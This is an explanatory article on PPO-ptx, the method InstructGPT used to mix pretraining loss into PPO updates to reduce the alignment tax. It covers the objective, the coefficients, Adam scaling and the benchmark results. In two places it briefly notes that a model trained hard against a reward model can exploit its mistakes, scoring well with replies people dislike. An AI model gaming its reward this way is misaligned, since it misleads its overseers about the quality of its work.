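# Mixing pretraining or supervised loss into PPO updates for language models

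## Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the benchmark losses it caused

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write replies that people rate highly. In 2022 OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a model that continues whatever text it receives, into InstructGPT, a family of models that follow instructions. People preferred InstructGPT's replies to GPT-3's by a wide margin. But the training also made the models worse at some things GPT-3 could already do, such as answering questions about a paragraph. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by continuing to train the models on ordinary text, mostly from the web, throughout the reinforcement learning. It named the combination PPO-ptx.

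### From next-token prediction to PPO

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the model processes an enormous body of text, and an optimizer adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside the model, 175 billion of them in the largest GPT-3) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity that goes up is the log-likelihood of the text:

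$$\log \pi(x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here π is the model, x is a passage, x_t is its t-th token and x_{<t} is everything before that token. A token the model gave probability 0.5 adds −0.69 to the sum, while one it gave 0.01 adds −4.6, so tokens the model considered unlikely lower the sum much more. The formula does not measure whether a sentence is true or useful. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that pretraining reinforces every token equally, and that the resulting model cannot distinguish preferred outputs from poor ones. If asked a question, it may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

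Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI dealt with this. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgment. They first wrote good replies to some of roughly 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on these demonstrations. Like pretraining, this supervised fine-tuning raises the log-likelihood of text, but the text is a person's reply and the model predicts it given the prompt.

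Writing example answers is slow and ranking answers is easier, so the contractors also ranked four to nine machine-written replies to each of some 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a single score. Training adjusts the network so that the difference between two replies' scores gives the log-odds that a contractor prefers the higher-scoring reply. When the scores differ by 1, a contractor prefers that reply about 73 percent of the time.

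In the reinforcement learning stage, which comes next, the language model receives a prompt and writes a reply, the reward model scores the reply, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games.

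PPO alternates between collecting samples and learning from them. For each token in a reply, it needs an estimate of how much better the outcome was than expected, called the token's advantage. A separate network, the value model, predicts the expected outcome. The optimizer raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. Collecting samples takes a lot of compute, and taking many steps on the same batch would reduce the number needed, but Schulman and colleagues found that doing this naively often led to destructively large updates.

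PPO discourages large policy changes by clipping the objective. Suppose the model gave a token probability 0.10 when it wrote the reply, and the token has a positive advantage. With the suggested clip range of 0.2, the objective improves until the probability reaches 0.12, and raising it further gains nothing. For a token with a negative advantage, the objective stops improving once the probability falls to 0.08. The clip removes only the gain from moving too far. If an update lowers a good token's probability, the objective still falls by the full amount. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82. The same objective without a clip or penalty averaged −0.39, which was negative only because of a very low score on one task.

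The clip compares the model with itself at the start of the current round. Nothing in it prevents a few hundred small rounds from adding up to a long journey, and in RLHF a long journey is risky, because the reward model is only a stand-in for the labelers. A model that trains against it hard enough can find replies that score well and that people would dislike. RLHF therefore usually subtracts a penalty from the reward:

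$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's reply, and r is the reward model's score. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning. Averaged over the trained model's own replies, the log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The subtracted term is therefore called the KL penalty, and β the KL coefficient. Since the log-probability of a reply is a sum over its tokens, training can apply the penalty token by token. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. If the reference model gives a token probability 0.1 and the trained model has raised that to 0.5, the penalty for writing the token is about 0.03. This is small, but such penalties add up over a reply of several hundred tokens.

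### An 18-point drop in reading comprehension

SQuADv2 is a reading comprehension test in which the model gets a paragraph and a question, and must either answer from the paragraph or state that the answer is not there. The F1 score measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, here on a scale of 0 to 100. In the few-shot version, the prompt also contains four other paragraphs with their questions and answers, to show the format.

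The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 69.75 on this test. After RLHF with plain PPO, a model of the same size scored 51.95, lower than the 58.86 of the smallest GPT-3 in the comparison, which had 1.3 billion parameters.

The general problem, long known as catastrophic forgetting, is that a neural network can abruptly lose what it learned before when it learns something new. The same parameters serve old and new skills, so if the training loss covers only the new task, the optimizer will change any parameter that helps with new skills, even if this damages old ones.

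Ouyang and colleagues used a different name, the alignment tax. Alignment means making an AI system act as people intend, and the tax is the capability that a model loses through alignment training, usually measured on benchmarks such as SQuADv2. People often treat the tax and forgetting as the same thing. For example, *CONGRAD* (2025), a paper on training multilingual models from preferences, describes the tax as the loss of basic ability that follows when a model forgets some of its knowledge. But the tax is a drop in a score, and forgetting is only one possible explanation for it. A model might also still know the answer but get a lower F1 score because it adds extra words to make the answer a polite sentence.

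PPO-ptx adds the log-likelihood of passages from GPT-3's pretraining text, multiplied by a mixing coefficient, to the objective that PPO maximizes. Each update then pushes the model both toward replies that the reward model scores highly and toward predicting pretraining text well.

### Why a tax is a safety problem

The term "alignment tax" covers more than benchmark losses such as lost points on reading comprehension. It means any additional cost of making an AI system aligned, compared with leaving it unaligned. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who credited the idea to the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry, Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to get people to pay it, by persuading them or helping them coordinate. The other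 is to reduce it through technical work, which is what PPO-ptx attempts to do.

Ouyang and colleagues argued that if an aligned model is worse at a task, people who need that task done have a reason to use the unaligned one. "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption," they wrote. They were less concerned with GPT-3 than with later, far more capable systems, whose developers would face the same choice with more at stake. On this view, a fix for benchmark losses that needs few extra resources is part of making alignment methods usable.

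The argument works only if someone wants the lost ability, and the evidence from 2022 is mixed. By the researchers' count, classification and question answering made up about 18 percent of what OpenAI's customers used the models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. A customer who wanted to extract answers from contracts might have gone back to GPT-3 because of the drop in SQuADv2 performance, but one who wanted advertising copy would have had little reason to.

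Alignment does not always lower benchmark scores. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) tested a much lighter method, a prompt that showed the model a helpful, honest and harmless assistant at work. On two Python coding tests, the prompt made the small models significantly worse but the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models noticeably better. The size and even the sign of the alignment tax therefore had to be measured case by case.

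### Earlier mixtures of likelihood and reward

Several groups had already added a likelihood loss to a reward years before 2022. They did so between 2015 and 2017 with recurrent networks, the standard text generators of the time. Their rewards were automatic scores such as BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, which count the word sequences an output shares with a human-written reference.

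In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) criticized plain likelihood training for two reasons. A model trained only on correct text gets no practice in continuing from its own mistakes, a mismatch they called exposure bias. The loss is also computed one word at a time, while the test scores the whole sentence. Reinforcement learning addresses both problems, but a model that starts by choosing randomly from a vocabulary of around 10,000 words has little chance of producing a sentence worth rewarding. The researchers never got REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, to converge from a random start in a reasonable time.

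Their system, MIXER, starts with a model already trained with the likelihood loss. It keeps that loss for all but the last two or three words of each sentence and applies REINFORCE to those. It then moves the boundary back a few words at a time until only REINFORCE remains. On translation between German and English, BLEU rose from 17.74 to 20.73. *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) reports that MIXER was very sensitive to the schedule for removing the likelihood loss.

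In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), Google's translation team first trained on likelihood until the model stopped improving, then used reinforcement learning to maximize the expected reward plus 0.017 times the log-likelihood. They said they kept the likelihood term to stabilize training. English-to-French BLEU rose from 38.95 to 39.92, but English-to-German did not improve. On a scale of 0 to 6, people rated the French translations 4.46 on average before reinforcement learning and 4.44 after. The team concluded that the method might be improving the metric and not the translations, and left it out of their experiments on Google's production data.

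The precedent nearest to InstructGPT in form is a summarizer from Salesforce. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained one version on ROUGE alone and another on a weighted sum of the reward loss and the likelihood loss. On news articles the reward-only version had the higher ROUGE-1 score, 41.16 against 39.87, and it wrote badly, with sentences that broke off and stray fragments at the end. Human raters gave it 4.18 out of 10 for readability. The mixed version got 7.04, slightly above the 6.76 of a model trained on likelihood alone. The raters saw only 100 articles, but a gap of nearly three points is hard to put down to chance. (The summarizer's formula also contains a γ, set to 0.9984, which multiplies the reward loss. In InstructGPT's formula γ multiplies the pretraining term, so the two values are not comparable.)

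In all three systems, the likelihood loss and the reward came from the same task. The translator trained on reference translations, and the summarizer on reference summaries. The extra loss got learning started, kept it stable or kept the output readable. It was not meant to protect other abilities, and these networks had hardly any, since each was built for a single task. OpenAI's GPT-3 could do dozens of tasks without separate training for each, so further training could make it worse at some of them.

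PPO-ptx more closely resembles replay, a technique from continual learning, the study of networks that learn a series of tasks one after another. Replay mixes examples from earlier tasks into training on the current one, so that the loss still penalizes getting worse at the earlier tasks. The replayed examples usually come from the same tasks the network is meant to stay good at. Ouyang and colleagues applied the idea more loosely. They drew random passages from GPT-3's pretraining data instead of using reading-comprehension questions, and relied on general practice at prediction to restore reading comprehension.

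## How the extra loss enters a PPO update

Adding the pretraining term leaves PPO's sampling, scoring and clipping as they were.

### The combined objective

In slightly simplified notation, the objective that Ouyang and colleagues maximize is

$$J(\phi) = \underset{x\sim P,\ y\sim \pi_\phi}{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\big(\log \pi_\phi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)\Big] + \gamma \underset{z\sim C}{\mathbb{E}}\big[\log \pi_\phi(z)\big]$$

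The first half is the reward minus the KL penalty, with r, β and π_ref as before. The model in training is π_φ, and its parameters are φ. 𝔼 means an average over whatever is written beneath it. Here, that is prompts x from P, the set of prompts from OpenAI's customers, each paired with a reply y that the current model wrote.

The second half of the formula is the pretraining term. Here z is a passage from the pretraining corpus C, with no prompt or reply, and γ is the mixing coefficient. Setting γ = 0 gives plain PPO.

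The optimizer needs the gradient of the objective, which gives how fast the objective rises as each parameter increases. The pretraining term's gradient is easy to compute because the passages stay the same whatever the model does. The gradient of the first half of the objective is harder to compute because changing φ changes which replies the model writes, so PPO has to sample replies and estimate the gradient from how well they score.

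The formula also leaves out PPO's clipping. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives a version closer to what the code computes, with the pretraining term added to the clipped objective. Written out with InstructGPT's clip range of 0.2, it is

$$\underset{t}{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 0.8, 1.2)\,A_t\big)\Big] + \gamma \underset{z\sim C}{\mathbb{E}}\big[\log \pi_\phi(z)\big]$$

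where A_t is the advantage of token t, and ρ_t is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The KL penalty is still there, inside the rewards from which PPO estimates the advantages. The clip covers only the first term.

The two terms are more alike than they look. Right after sampling, every ρ_t is 1, and the gradient of the PPO term is an average of

$$A_t\, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

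over the tokens of the replies. The gradient of the pretraining term has the same form, with tokens from the corpus in place of the model's own and the constant γ in place of A_t. So, leaving aside how the code averages, PPO-ptx treats each pretraining token as if it were an action with an advantage of γ. That advantage is always positive, and it never depends on the reward model.

### One iteration, step by step

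Each iteration started with 512 customer prompts. The full run had 256,000 episodes, each with one prompt and one reply. The prompt set contained about 31,000 different prompts, so the model answered each one about eight times. Prompts and replies could each be up to about 1,000 tokens long.

The reward model, which had 6 billion parameters regardless of the language model's size, gives each reply one score. The researchers had shifted its scores to make the contractors' demonstrations average 0, so a positive score is above that of the average demonstration. Training then subtracts a KL penalty at each token. For example, if a reply scores 1.2 and its log-ratio to the reference model adds up to 15, the total penalty with β = 0.02 is 0.3, which leaves 0.9. PPO then estimates the advantages with the value model, which also has 6 billion parameters and starts as a copy of the reward model.

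The 512 episodes are then split at random into eight minibatches of 64. For each minibatch, the code computes the PPO gradient and stores it in a buffer. It then computes the gradient on a batch of pretraining passages, multiplies it by 27.8 and adds it to the same buffer. Only then does the optimizer take a step, using the sum. In pseudocode:

```
repeat 500 times:
    prompts    = 512 customer prompts
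    replies    = model.generate(prompts)
    rewards    = reward_model(prompts, replies)      # one score per reply
    rewards   -= beta * (logp_model - logp_ref)      # applied per token
    advantages = estimate(rewards, value_model)

    for minibatch in random_split(episodes, size=64):
        backward( ppo_clip_loss(minibatch) )         # fills the buffer
        passages = 512 pretraining passages
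        backward( gamma * next_token_loss(passages) )  # adds to it
        optimizer.step()                             # one step on the sum
        clear the buffer
        update value_model
```

Training code minimizes losses, so both the PPO and language-model terms appear with their signs reversed. OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.ppo_trainer*, from an open-source training library, runs a backward pass on the PPO loss, then another on the weighted language-model loss, and then takes a single optimizer step. The coefficient on the language-model loss defaults to 0.

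InstructGPT's training went through each batch of 512 episodes once, in eight steps. Only the first step used replies from exactly the current model. By the last step, seven updates had changed the model, each including a pretraining gradient. The ratio ρ_t reflects all of these changes, so a pretraining gradient can move a reply token's ratio past the clip limit even if the reward gradient would not.

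The researchers also used pretraining data before the reinforcement learning. They mixed in 10 percent when fine-tuning GPT-3 on the demonstrations for two epochs (full passes through the data), because they found that this helped PPO. All the reinforcement learning runs, including those with γ = 0, used the resulting model as both the starting point and the reference model. The plain PPO model therefore lost 18 points on SQuADv2 even though its starting point had been fine-tuned partly on pretraining text.

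### Data and compute

The researchers used eight pretraining passages per episode. If the code spreads them evenly over the minibatches, the amounts are:

| | Per optimizer step | Per iteration | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 64 | 512 | 256,000 |
| Pretraining passages | 512 | 4,096 | about 2.05 million |
| Pretraining tokens, at most | 1.0 million | 8.4 million | 4.2 billion |
| Optimizer steps | 1 | 8 | 4,000 |

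The token counts are upper limits because they assume that every passage fills the model's context of about 2,000 tokens. Replies are at most 1,000 tokens each, so they total at most about 260 million tokens over the run. Most of the tokens in a PPO-ptx run can therefore come from pretraining data.

If the code averages the loss over passages, the extra passages give a less noisy estimate of the same gradient without making the pretraining term stronger. Averaging over eight times as many passages cuts the random error by a factor of about 2.8. Ouyang and colleagues describe this benefit, and they chose eight times as many as a compromise between noise and speed.

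Mixing in pretraining data doubled the training time of the PPO run. Training the 175-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second). Supervised fine-tuning had taken 4.9 petaflop/s-days and pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so the PPO-ptx run used less than 2 percent as much compute as pretraining.

A rough estimate suggests that most of the 60 petaflop/s-days went to the pretraining term. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training 175 billion parameters on 4.2 billion tokens takes about 51 petaflop/s-days. Shorter passages would lower this estimate.

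The pretraining term accounts for most of the arithmetic but only doubles the time, probably because writing replies is slow for reasons other than arithmetic. A model writes one token at a time, running once for each, but it can process all the tokens of an existing passage at once. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) describes this for Microsoft's open-source RLHF system. In its benchmark, with prompts and replies of 256 tokens each, generation made up about 20 percent of the computation but could take a large part of the total time, because it was limited by how fast data moved through memory. The pretraining term needs no generation and no reward model, so hardware can run its operations quickly.

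Yao and colleagues included the pretraining term in their system as an option called Mixture Training. They warned that it and another optional feature increase memory use and training costs, and noted that other recent projects often left both out.

### Why γ = 27.8 means little in another codebase

A coefficient of 27.8 can't be compared directly with the 0.017 that Google's translation team used for its likelihood term, because a coefficient only has meaning within the code that uses it. The largest source of confusion is how the code adds up tokens.

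As written, the pretraining term sums the log-probabilities of the tokens in a passage. If a 2,048-token passage averages −2 per token, the sum is −4,096. Many programs report the average instead, which is −2. The gradients also differ by a factor of 2,048, so a γ of 27.8 on the averaged loss has the same effect as a γ of about 0.014 on the summed loss. Ouyang and colleagues do not specify which loss their code used.

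Libraries differ in whether they sum or average the loss over tokens. The loss function in NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.loss.masked_ce* sums by default. In Twinkle, another training library, the default is the average, according to its *Cross Entropy* page. However, Twinkle's Transformers models currently use the sum and divide by the number of valid tokens just before the optimizer step, so someone who read only the loss function would get the scale wrong.

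The PPO loss has the same ambiguity. The open-source library verl can average it over all tokens in a batch, sum it within each reply and then average over replies, or average it within each reply and then over replies. For replies of 200 tokens, the second option makes the PPO gradient 200 times as large as the first, so γ would have to be 200 times as large to keep the same balance between the two losses.

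Rewards and advantages can also change scale. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* lists reward normalization and "whitening", which rescales rewards to a standard spread, among the details a reproduction has to handle. In the training toolkit Swift, reward whitening is optional and off by default. OpenDILab's trainer normalizes the advantages before each round of updates for most of its advantage estimators. If the raw advantages had a standard deviation of 0.25, normalizing it to 1 would make the PPO gradient four times as large, so an unchanged γ would have a quarter of its former weight relative to that gradient. This factor changes during training because the spread of the raw advantages changes as the model and the value model improve.

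The text used to compute the extra loss can also differ. *Safe RLHF* (2023) adds a "PTX" loss to its reinforcement learning loss and calls the coefficient γ, as InstructGPT does. But its developers had no access to the pretraining data, so they computed the loss on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and replies, which makes it a supervised loss.

The size of the pretraining gradient after multiplication by γ, relative to the size of the PPO gradient, would be easier to compare across training setups than γ alone. This ratio also helps explain how a coefficient as large as 27.8 can be reasonable. A model that has recently finished pretraining is already close to the best it can do on that text, so different passages push a parameter in opposite directions, and the average gradient over hundreds of passages may be quite small.

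### The effect of Adam

InstructGPT was trained with Adam, as most language models are. Adam divides each step by a running estimate of the combined gradient's size, so raising γ enlarges the pretraining part of the step and generally shrinks the reward part. In plain gradient descent, where each step is the gradient times a fixed learning rate, raising γ would change only the pretraining part.

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced the optimizer. For each parameter it keeps a running average m of the recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and it changes the parameter by

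$$\text{learning rate} \times \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

If every gradient is multiplied by a constant c, m grows by a factor of c and v by a factor of c². Adam divides m by the square root of v, so c cancels, and the learning rate sets the approximate size of each step however large the gradients are. According to *Unit Scaling* (2023), the cancellation is exact only if c stays the same throughout training and ε, a tiny number that Adam adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, is zero.

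Adam cancels the overall scale of the summed gradient, but not the relative sizes of its terms. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) shows this in a forecasting model trained on three data sources. When the loss gave sources with larger values larger gradients, the model learned those sources first and the small-valued source last, under both Adam and the simplest optimizer. With a loss that removed the differences in scale, all three reached the target together in about 10 steps.

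So γ still matters under Adam, but mainly as a choice of direction. The effect is easiest to see with a simplification that *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) uses in its derivations, where the Adam step is the learning rate times the gradient divided by its overall length. Suppose the PPO gradient has length 1 and the pretraining gradient length 0.1, and that the two are orthogonal, meaning that a small step along one does not change the other's objective. These lengths are invented. With γ = 27.8 the pretraining part grows to 2.78, and by Pythagoras the combined gradient has length

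$$\sqrt{1^2 + 2.78^2} \approx 2.95$$

Scaling it back to length 1 leaves 1/2.95, or 0.34, for the reward. With other values of γ:

| γ | Combined length | Reward part of a unit step | Pretraining part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 27.8 | 2.95 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| 55.6 | 5.65 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

Raising γ from 27.8 to 55.6 barely changes the pretraining part of the update but nearly halves the reward part. Once γ is large enough, raising it further has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate for the reward.

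This matters for anyone comparing runs with different values of γ at one learning rate. The run with the larger γ may keep its benchmark scores partly because the pretraining text protects them, and partly because it has moved less far toward the reward in the same number of steps. (Ouyang and colleagues did search over learning rates both with and without the pretraining term.)

Real gradients may not be orthogonal. If the two in the example had a cosine of −0.2, the reward part at γ = 27.8 would fall from 0.34 to 0.16. A small positive cosine would raise it.

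The bigger simplification is the use of a single overall length. Adam rescales each parameter separately, which can change the answer completely. Suppose a model has two parameters, one that affects only the reward and one that affects only the pretraining loss. The gradients are still orthogonal, but Adam gives each parameter a full-sized step, and γ cancels out of both steps. The trade-off in the table arises only in parameters that affect both losses. In a language model, that is probably nearly all of them, since the same network generates the replies and predicts the passages.

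Noise also affects the step size. Kingma and Ba point out that when a parameter's gradient keeps changing sign, m shrinks while v does not, so the step gets smaller. PPO gradients from 64 replies are likely to be noisy, and multiplying the pretraining gradient by 27.8 multiplies its noise too. Using eight passages per episode makes the pretraining gradient steadier, which should let the reward have more effect on the update.

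All of this depends on adding the gradients before the optimizer step. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) tested the alternative, a separate Adam optimizer for each loss, on networks trained for several tasks at once. The loss weights then had no effect on any parameter, whereas with one Adam for all the losses they still affected the parameters that the tasks shared. A PPO-ptx implementation with separate optimizers would take equally large pretraining steps at γ = 1 and γ = 27.8.

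## What the InstructGPT experiments found

Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, each with and without the pretraining term. At the largest size, the term raised the few-shot SQuADv2 score from 51.95 to 69.93, just above GPT-3's 69.75. Other results were more mixed. Some scores recovered only when the prompt contained worked examples, and models trained with the term gave fewer true answers on a test of common misconceptions.

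### Benchmark scores of the largest models

Plain PPO also lowered scores on DROP, HellaSwag and French-to-English translation. DROP questions require a little counting or comparing, such as finding which age group in a paragraph of census figures had the second most people. Like SQuADv2, DROP is scored by F1. Each HellaSwag question gives the start of a short scene and four continuations, only one of which makes sense. The model doesn't write any text, and its answer is the continuation to which it assigns the highest probability per token. Translation is scored by BLEU.

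The table compares four models with 175 billion parameters. "SFT" is GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning alone. The last column divides PPO-ptx's gain over PPO by GPT-3's lead over PPO, so 100 percent means that adding the pretraining term brought the score back to GPT-3's level.

| Benchmark | Prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | zero-shot | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 | 78% |
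| | few-shot | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 | 101% |
| DROP (F1) | zero-shot | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 | 15% |
| | few-shot | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 | 74% |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 168% |
| | few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 191% |
| French to English (BLEU) | zero-shot | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 | 34.28 | 69% |
| | few-shot | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 | 76% |

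With examples in the prompt, the pretraining term recovered about three quarters or more of the lost performance on all four benchmarks. Without examples, it recovered very little on DROP.

The smaller models did worse in the zero-shot setting. On SQuADv2, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 45.37 with PPO and 45.46 with PPO-ptx, while GPT-3 of that size scored 51.97. At 6 billion parameters, the pretraining term made no difference on SQuADv2 either, and it lowered the DROP score from 12.34 to 10.64. Ouyang and colleagues nevertheless wrote in the preprint that the term mitigated the regressions "on all datasets", but they dropped those three words from the conference version.

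Plain PPO did not damage everything. The largest model classified the sentiment of film reviews as well after PPO as before, with 94.4 percent correct in the few-shot setting. On RTE, a test of whether one statement follows from another, few-shot accuracy rose from 61.4 percent to 71.1 percent with PPO and 76.5 percent with PPO-ptx. (The scores for the two summarization benchmarks are identical for all twelve models, which must be a copying mistake, so they are no help.)

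### Why worked examples made such a difference

The form of the answers probably explains much of the gap on DROP. The correct answer to the question about age groups is "25 to 44". A model that replied "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44" would be right, but only 3 of its 12 words would match, for an F1 of about 40 out of 100. The models learned from the contractors' demonstrations to write replies for people, and the zero-shot prompt has no instruction to answer with only a phrase. The few-shot prompt contains four other passages with answers, so the model can copy their style.

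The SFT model's scores fit this explanation. It scored almost 12 points below GPT-3 on zero-shot DROP but slightly above it on the few-shot version, and four examples are very unlikely to have restored an ability that fine-tuning had destroyed. Plain PPO is harder to explain because it stayed 7.5 points below GPT-3 even with examples. The scores alone don't establish whether it lost some of its reading ability or kept writing full sentences despite the examples.

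A test that Ouyang and colleagues ran to measure social bias gives a closer look at what the pretraining term preserves. CrowS-Pairs consists of 1,508 pairs of nearly identical sentences. In one pair, a man who is "an especially hard worker" is called Carl in one sentence and Jerome in the other. The researchers computed how evenly each model divided its probability between the two sentences, on a scale where 1 means no preference:

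| Model size | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 0.448 | 0.355 | 0.448 |
| 6 billion | 0.430 | 0.361 | 0.434 |
| 175 billion | 0.410 | 0.326 | 0.413 |

PPO-ptx matches GPT-3 almost exactly at every size, but they no longer matched when the researchers put an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased before the sentences. The largest GPT-3 then scored 0.362, PPO 0.270 and PPO-ptx 0.243. These scores are averages, so models with similar scores could still differ on individual pairs. Even so, PPO-ptx seems to have stayed close to GPT-3 without an instruction, and adding one seems to have brought out the behavior that RLHF had trained.

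If so, it makes sense that few-shot scores recovered best. A prompt with several solved examples resembles a document with a repeating pattern, and pretraining teaches the model to continue such documents.

On HellaSwag, which also depends on the probabilities a model gives to ordinary text, PPO-ptx beat GPT-3 at all three sizes. One possible reason is that the PPO-ptx models trained on up to 4.2 billion additional tokens of pretraining text, while the GPT-3 models in the comparison got none. A GPT-3 trained further on the same text would have been a better baseline for this result.

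### Tuning γ and testing a stronger KL penalty

To choose the mixing coefficient γ, Ouyang and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with a range of values. For each model, they measured scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, as well as the validation reward, which is the reward model's average score for replies to prompts kept out of training. Scores on both benchmarks recovered when γ was at least 20, though some tasks were more sensitive to γ than others. The validation reward fell as γ rose. The researchers chose 27.8, which seemed to work at all three model sizes.

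The recovery in this sweep was probably in few-shot performance. The final 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained with γ = 27.8, scored 58.33 on few-shot SQuADv2, close to GPT-3's 58.86, but its zero-shot score was no better than plain PPO's.

Labelers also rated replies from 1 to 7, and their ratings barely changed with γ. Some of the lost reward may therefore not have mattered to people. Reward models trained on the labelers' rankings predicted those same labelers' choices only 72.4 percent of the time, so a slightly lower reward does not necessarily mean a worse reply. The ratings may also have been too coarse to show a small decline.

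A simpler remedy would be to omit the pretraining term and increase the KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model with γ = 0, raising β in steps up to 2.0, a hundred times the default. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the validation reward dropped sharply because the penalty became so large. A reply whose log-ratio to the reference model adds up to 15 loses 0.3 points of reward at the default β, but 30 points at β = 2.0, which few replies could offset.

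The failure to recover is stranger, since a model that matched its reference model exactly would have the same benchmark scores. The choice of reference model does not explain the failure, because the researchers got similar results with both the model PPO started from and the original GPT-3.

The researchers concluded that the pretraining data was critical for preserving the original model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement that accompanied the paper, also states in a footnote that mixing in this data was more effective than raising the KL coefficient. The evidence is clear for the 1.3-billion model on these two benchmarks, but the researchers report no such sweep at 6 or 175 billion parameters. Plain PPO's effect varied with model size, lowering few-shot SQuADv2 scores by about 11 points for the smallest model and about 18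 for the largest.

The KL penalty was still needed with the pretraining term. Contractors gave poor ratings to models trained with a KL coefficient β of 0 or 2.0, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. Predicting web text well does little to stop a model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes when it answers a customer.

### Data ratio, run length, starting model and learning rate

Ouyang and colleagues varied the number of pretraining passages per episode while keeping γ fixed. With four passages instead of the usual eight, the loss on pretraining text often rose during the run, even though the models were training on that kind of text. With 32, human ratings were better in preliminary experiments, but training took several times as long.

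With 32 passages, more pretraining text apparently led to replies that people liked more, which is surprising if one expects the pretraining term to lower the reward. Extra passages at a fixed γ mainly reduce noise, so part of the term's harm to reply quality may come from a noisy gradient rather than from a conflict between predicting text and pleasing people. The researchers give no figures for these runs, so this explanation is tentative.

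The pretraining term protected benchmark performance less well as training went on. The researchers ran PPO-ptx on the 1.3-billion-parameter model for 512,000 episodes, twice the usual number, with three random seeds. On DROP and SQuADv2, the model began above GPT-3 and ended slightly below it. The pretraining term therefore slowed the decline but did not stop it, and the final models' benchmark scores depend partly on when training ended. The researchers saw no benefit from training beyond 256,000 episodes. By 512,000, the model would have answered each of the 31,000 prompts about 16 times, and the researchers left open whether more prompts or a larger model would change these results.

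They also compared starting models trained on the demonstrations for one or two epochs, with 0, 10 or 50 percent pretraining data mixed in. In human ratings after PPO, only the 10 percent mix stood out, though the researchers added that PPO did not seem very sensitive to the choice. They report no benchmark scores for this comparison, so it does not show whether pretraining data at this earlier stage protects capabilities. Independent evidence is hard to find. When a Hugging Face user, BramVanroy, asked whether anyone had tested the 10 percent mix since, someone replied without citing any public ablation that confirmed it.

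Adding the pretraining term made the results depend less on the learning rate. Ouyang and colleagues trained 1.3- and 6-billion-parameter models at rates from 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.55 × 10⁻⁵. Without the term, every run above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged, meaning that training broke down.

Smaller steps toward the reward under Adam may explain some of this. Training on pretraining text also helps keep the model's probabilities sensible when a batch of rewards pushes it toward odd outputs. The researchers did not try to separate these effects. For the 175-billion-parameter model, they had the resources to test only two learning rates, 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.74 × 10⁻⁶.

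### What labelers preferred

The researchers evaluated InstructGPT mainly by human preference. Labelers compared models' replies to prompts from customers whose data was kept out of training. They preferred the largest PPO-ptx model's replies to GPT-3's 85 ± 3% of the time, and 71 ± 4% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt that showed it how to follow instructions. A second group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

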